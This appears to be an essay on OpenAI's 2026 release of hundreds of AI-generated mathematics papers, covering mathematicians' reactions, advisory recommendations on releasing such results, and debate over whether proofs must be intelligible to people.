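The papers came from an internal model that OpenAI began training on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

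In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release during its first four days. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved, which is 6% of the problems the model tried. It reports special cases for another 27%. Of the results, 78 are counterexamples, and 42% have complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

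The prompts OpenAI used and summaries of the model's reasoning are available for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, readers have a finished paper and sometimes a Lean file, so they cannot see which approaches the model tried first or where the main idea appeared. In the unit distance case, even an edited summary of the reasoning helped people see how the model came to increase the degree of its number systems.

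### What mathematicians had asked for

OpenAI writes in its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it consulted an independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study and drew on their recommendations. OpenAI had approached some members of the group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's nine members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who both wrote reflections on the unit distance proof. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, explains that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

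Consultation did not mean approval. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the release, opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The group had received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Its recommendations distinguish between two kinds of paper. If some mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. For papers that are "not yet understood by anybody", the group asks the company to do a good deal more, and OpenAI did part of it:

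| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with community-hosted alternatives under consideration |
| The prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computing used |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
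| An account of how the company chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Readable papers that cite earlier ideas | Papers, with a commitment to better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing nonprofit institutions | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

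The last row may matter most in the long run. AGMAI wants mathematicians to decide which results deserve study, even when a company produced them. OpenAI does not say in its announcement who will choose its workshop topics.

Three weeks later OpenAI changed its approach. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announces three further discoveries and describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand the new results and advise on how to release them. This is closer to what happened with the unit distance proof, but it covers only the three new discoveries, not the 372 problems from earlier in the month.

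### The first readers

The blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short reactions two days after the release. Many reactions in its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) express shock or worry about the future, but a few describe the papers.

Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list, including the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, which concerns two ways of defining the dimension of a group. Wu thought it perhaps not so surprising that the conjecture is false, but added, "but how?" Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the problems. He had not yet studied any of the solutions in detail, but at a glance the write-ups seemed to "vary wildly in quality". He expected checking and digesting all those proofs to take months.

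Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in another paper. Sauer found the trick and both papers in the model's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says could hardly be more different. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

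So at least some of the papers contain ideas that an expert can recognise within days. But Sauer had a large advantage because he was looking at his own method. A reader who did not know the trick would have had to discover that the two solutions share it.

Some papers are also hard to read on their own. One is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either of those papers when Leech and colleagues wrote.

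### A theorem about primes, six weeks later

The result with the clearest record so far concerns prime numbers. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip, and each sliver narrows with height.

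The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. It follows that the standard estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10⁸⁰ that is about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ under the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on one proof in the release: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

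There is little reason to doubt the theorem. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what was intended. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

People have made less progress in understanding the argument. Leech and colleagues report that it includes a new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers remain after one removes the multiples of various primes. The paper itself presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Two days after the release, in what he called a brief digest on his blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari described the theorem as "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues also point to one follow-up paper. But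 so far nobody seems to have published a human version of the whole proof, comparable to the companion paper on unit distances, or of any combinatorial construction in the release.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which made the bound of 7/8 for the zeta function obsolete after about six weeks. The October theorem also covers a wider family, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function does not settle. Otherwise, any lasting value of the October paper has to come from its method, which people can learn only by reading the proof, perhaps with an AI system's help.

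### "Only a tool and proxy"

The best-known objection to this way of doing mathematics predates the October release. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on its own website and on Tao's blog. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. Tao regrets that there was no time to consult more widely. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign and published his reasons.

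According to the declaration, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding and insight. The signatories warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) explains in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that solving a famous problem usually required a new idea. The solution was evidence that the idea was useful, and it brought recognition to people whose work outsiders could not otherwise judge. If AI can solve the same problem by sheer effort, without an idea that people can use, the solution no longer serves either purpose.

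Goedecke doubts the premise that AI proofs lack new ideas, and the October readers partly support him. Sauer saw creativity in the solutions that used his trick, and the paper on the zeta function contains a new sieve. The declaration's complaint about speed is stronger, because an idea on page 120 of a paper that nobody has read doesn't help mathematicians. Wilton expected to need months for his own area of group theory. Goedecke also suggests that knowing the answer makes a human proof easier to find, because nobody has to worry about wasting time on a false statement.

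Other critics question whether mathematicians live by the declaration themselves. The computational biologist Lior Pachter agrees that the companies' goals conflict with understanding, but in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) he says the same of the mathematical community, which in his view has not taken good care of its students and ideas. He has a point about incentives, since journals and prizes have long favoured people who solve old problems. The declaration may still be right about what mathematics is for, but these incentives help explain why the AI results hurt so much, because many careers depend on the proxy.

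Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he expects the meaning of understanding to change, as it has before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks it may likewise take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. The precedent is only partly convincing, because each part of the classification had at least one author who understood it when it appeared, and some of the October papers may have had none.

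### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In *AI's Riemann “proof” is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the more basic objection that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to serve their purpose. In practice, mathematicians often trust colleagues in other fields and use their results without checking them. A proof is special because anybody with enough knowledge can, in principle, go through it and stop relying on trust. The reader then believes the theorem because of the ideas that make it true, and can pass those ideas on.

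De Toffoli and Duede point out that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, so it is puzzling at first that they can establish theorems. The usual explanation is that a good proof could in principle be turned into a formal one, which makes formal proofs look like the ideal and ordinary proofs like rough approximations. De Toffoli and Duede think large numbers of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider this ideal. A computer can check such a proof without anybody understanding it, so the proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving readers the understanding they had always got from proofs.

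Someone who runs Lean on the zeta function proof does not have to take OpenAI's word for the theorem. In that respect, a formal proof gives more independence than a paper that only a handful of experts can follow. But it doesn't supply the ideas, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians used to get those together with the assurance that a theorem was true.

The magazine's introduction to their article goes further and wrongly states that no AI proof has given people insight or understanding. The nine mathematicians understood the unit distance proof, simplified it and explained it to others, and some of them used its central idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The proof could be shared from the start, but people had to work on it before they could share it easily, so intelligibility is a poor test of a proof on the day of its release. For most of the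 October papers, nobody knows yet whether people will come to understand them.

### Juhász on public knowledge

András Juhász of Oxford, who worked on the 2021 knot project, disagrees with people who want to keep AI away from certain problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematical research should increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refused because they valued the slow human process of running experiments. He says that excluding AI needs a public justification if mathematical problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, it is hard to say why the public should pay people to study them.

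The comparison works better for some results than for others. A cure helps patients even if no doctor understands it. A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof, and in October one theorem made unconditional many results that had depended on unproven assumptions about the zeta function. But Leech and colleagues see no practical use for that theorem, since the algorithms it affects were already fast. It matters mainly to people who want to understand prime numbers, and an unread proof gives them only part of what they want.

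Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but denies that this requires leaving problems unsolved. A proof that people can read and check gives them new techniques to study and generalise. His argument therefore depends on how readable the papers are, and Wilton found that their readability varied widely.

Wilton and Juhász also disagree about what happens to a field when its main problems are solved. Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives them structure, a measure of progress and long-term goals. Juhász replies that solved problems usually lead to deeper questions, and that this will now happen faster. The unit distance problem supports his view, because its solution led to new results within weeks. But several experts concentrated on that single proof, whereas most of the main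 problems in Wilton's field were solved in one day, and the field has far fewer experts per solved problem.

### Shorter proofs and familiar motifs

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in the 1980s, suggests that research on understanding programs could help people read Lean proofs, which are themselves a kind of program. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) describes the system he built for his thesis. The system searched a program for common patterns, or motifs, and replaced each one with a reference to a library. For example, a program that spells out in three places how to add up a list would end up with three short calls to a routine named "sum". He hoped that the rewritten program would be shorter and easier to understand.

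Letovsky similarly proposes measuring a proof by its length when it can use a shared library of definitions and theorems. A long AI proof may have a shorter equivalent that people would find easier to understand. An AI system can make a proof longer than necessary by repeating an argument where a mathematician would have introduced a definition.

Sauer's experience fits this idea well. He recognised one motif in two otherwise unrelated solutions, and naming it makes both arguments shorter to describe. The digested unit distance proof is also shorter than the original. But length alone is not a reliable guide. The computer check of the party problem takes only a few lines of code, yet it explains less than the argument about Anna. Letovsky could answer that the full proof includes every case the computer checks and is therefore very long. The cap set functions are harder for him to reconcile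 with the idea, because the longer of the two showed the symmetry more clearly. He allows that there may be other criteria, and that insight and comprehensibility may be different things.

He also says that people who demand insight are moving the goalposts, redefining intelligence whenever a machine reaches the old standard. This charge is unfair, at least to mathematicians, because in 1994 Thurston made the same demand of the four-colour proof.

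### A forum and credit for explaining

Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples wants to find readers for AI-generated papers. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) presents a website where people can post such papers and others can find gaps, point out earlier results, simplify the arguments and explain the main ideas. He calls this last task "humanization". He argues that a mathematician who turns a 50-page AI proof into five clear pages has made a real intellectual contribution. The site could record separately who generated a result, who verified it and who made it understandable.

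Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, the collection that contained Lackenby's problem, without checking every detail himself. He hopes that someone who cares about a problem will check its solution. On the Erdős problems website, strangers improved one another's work, but Bloom also saw long AI-written papers that nobody would read. A forum makes papers that need checking easier to find, but it does not ensure that anyone reads them. AGMAI calls for AI companies to take on more of the work by searching the literature and improving the writing before they release anything.

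Mathematicians would have more reason to do this reading if it helped their careers. At Harvard in late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed how research should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives to recognise different types of scholarly work, and that publication formats make more room for exposition, databases and interactive work. It also calls for curated collections of results and says subject experts should guide the construction of formal libraries. The report says that departments can use its suggestions for hiring and review immediately, but that many of the changes may mean more work for faculty at first.

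The Harvard CMSA report also asks universities and funding agencies to prioritize training and funding students and early-career mathematicians. Understanding a 199-page proof takes years of training. Henry Bradford wrote in his reaction for Proofs and Prompts that he was most worried about the next generation, because talented young people may no longer have enough incentive to train for that long.
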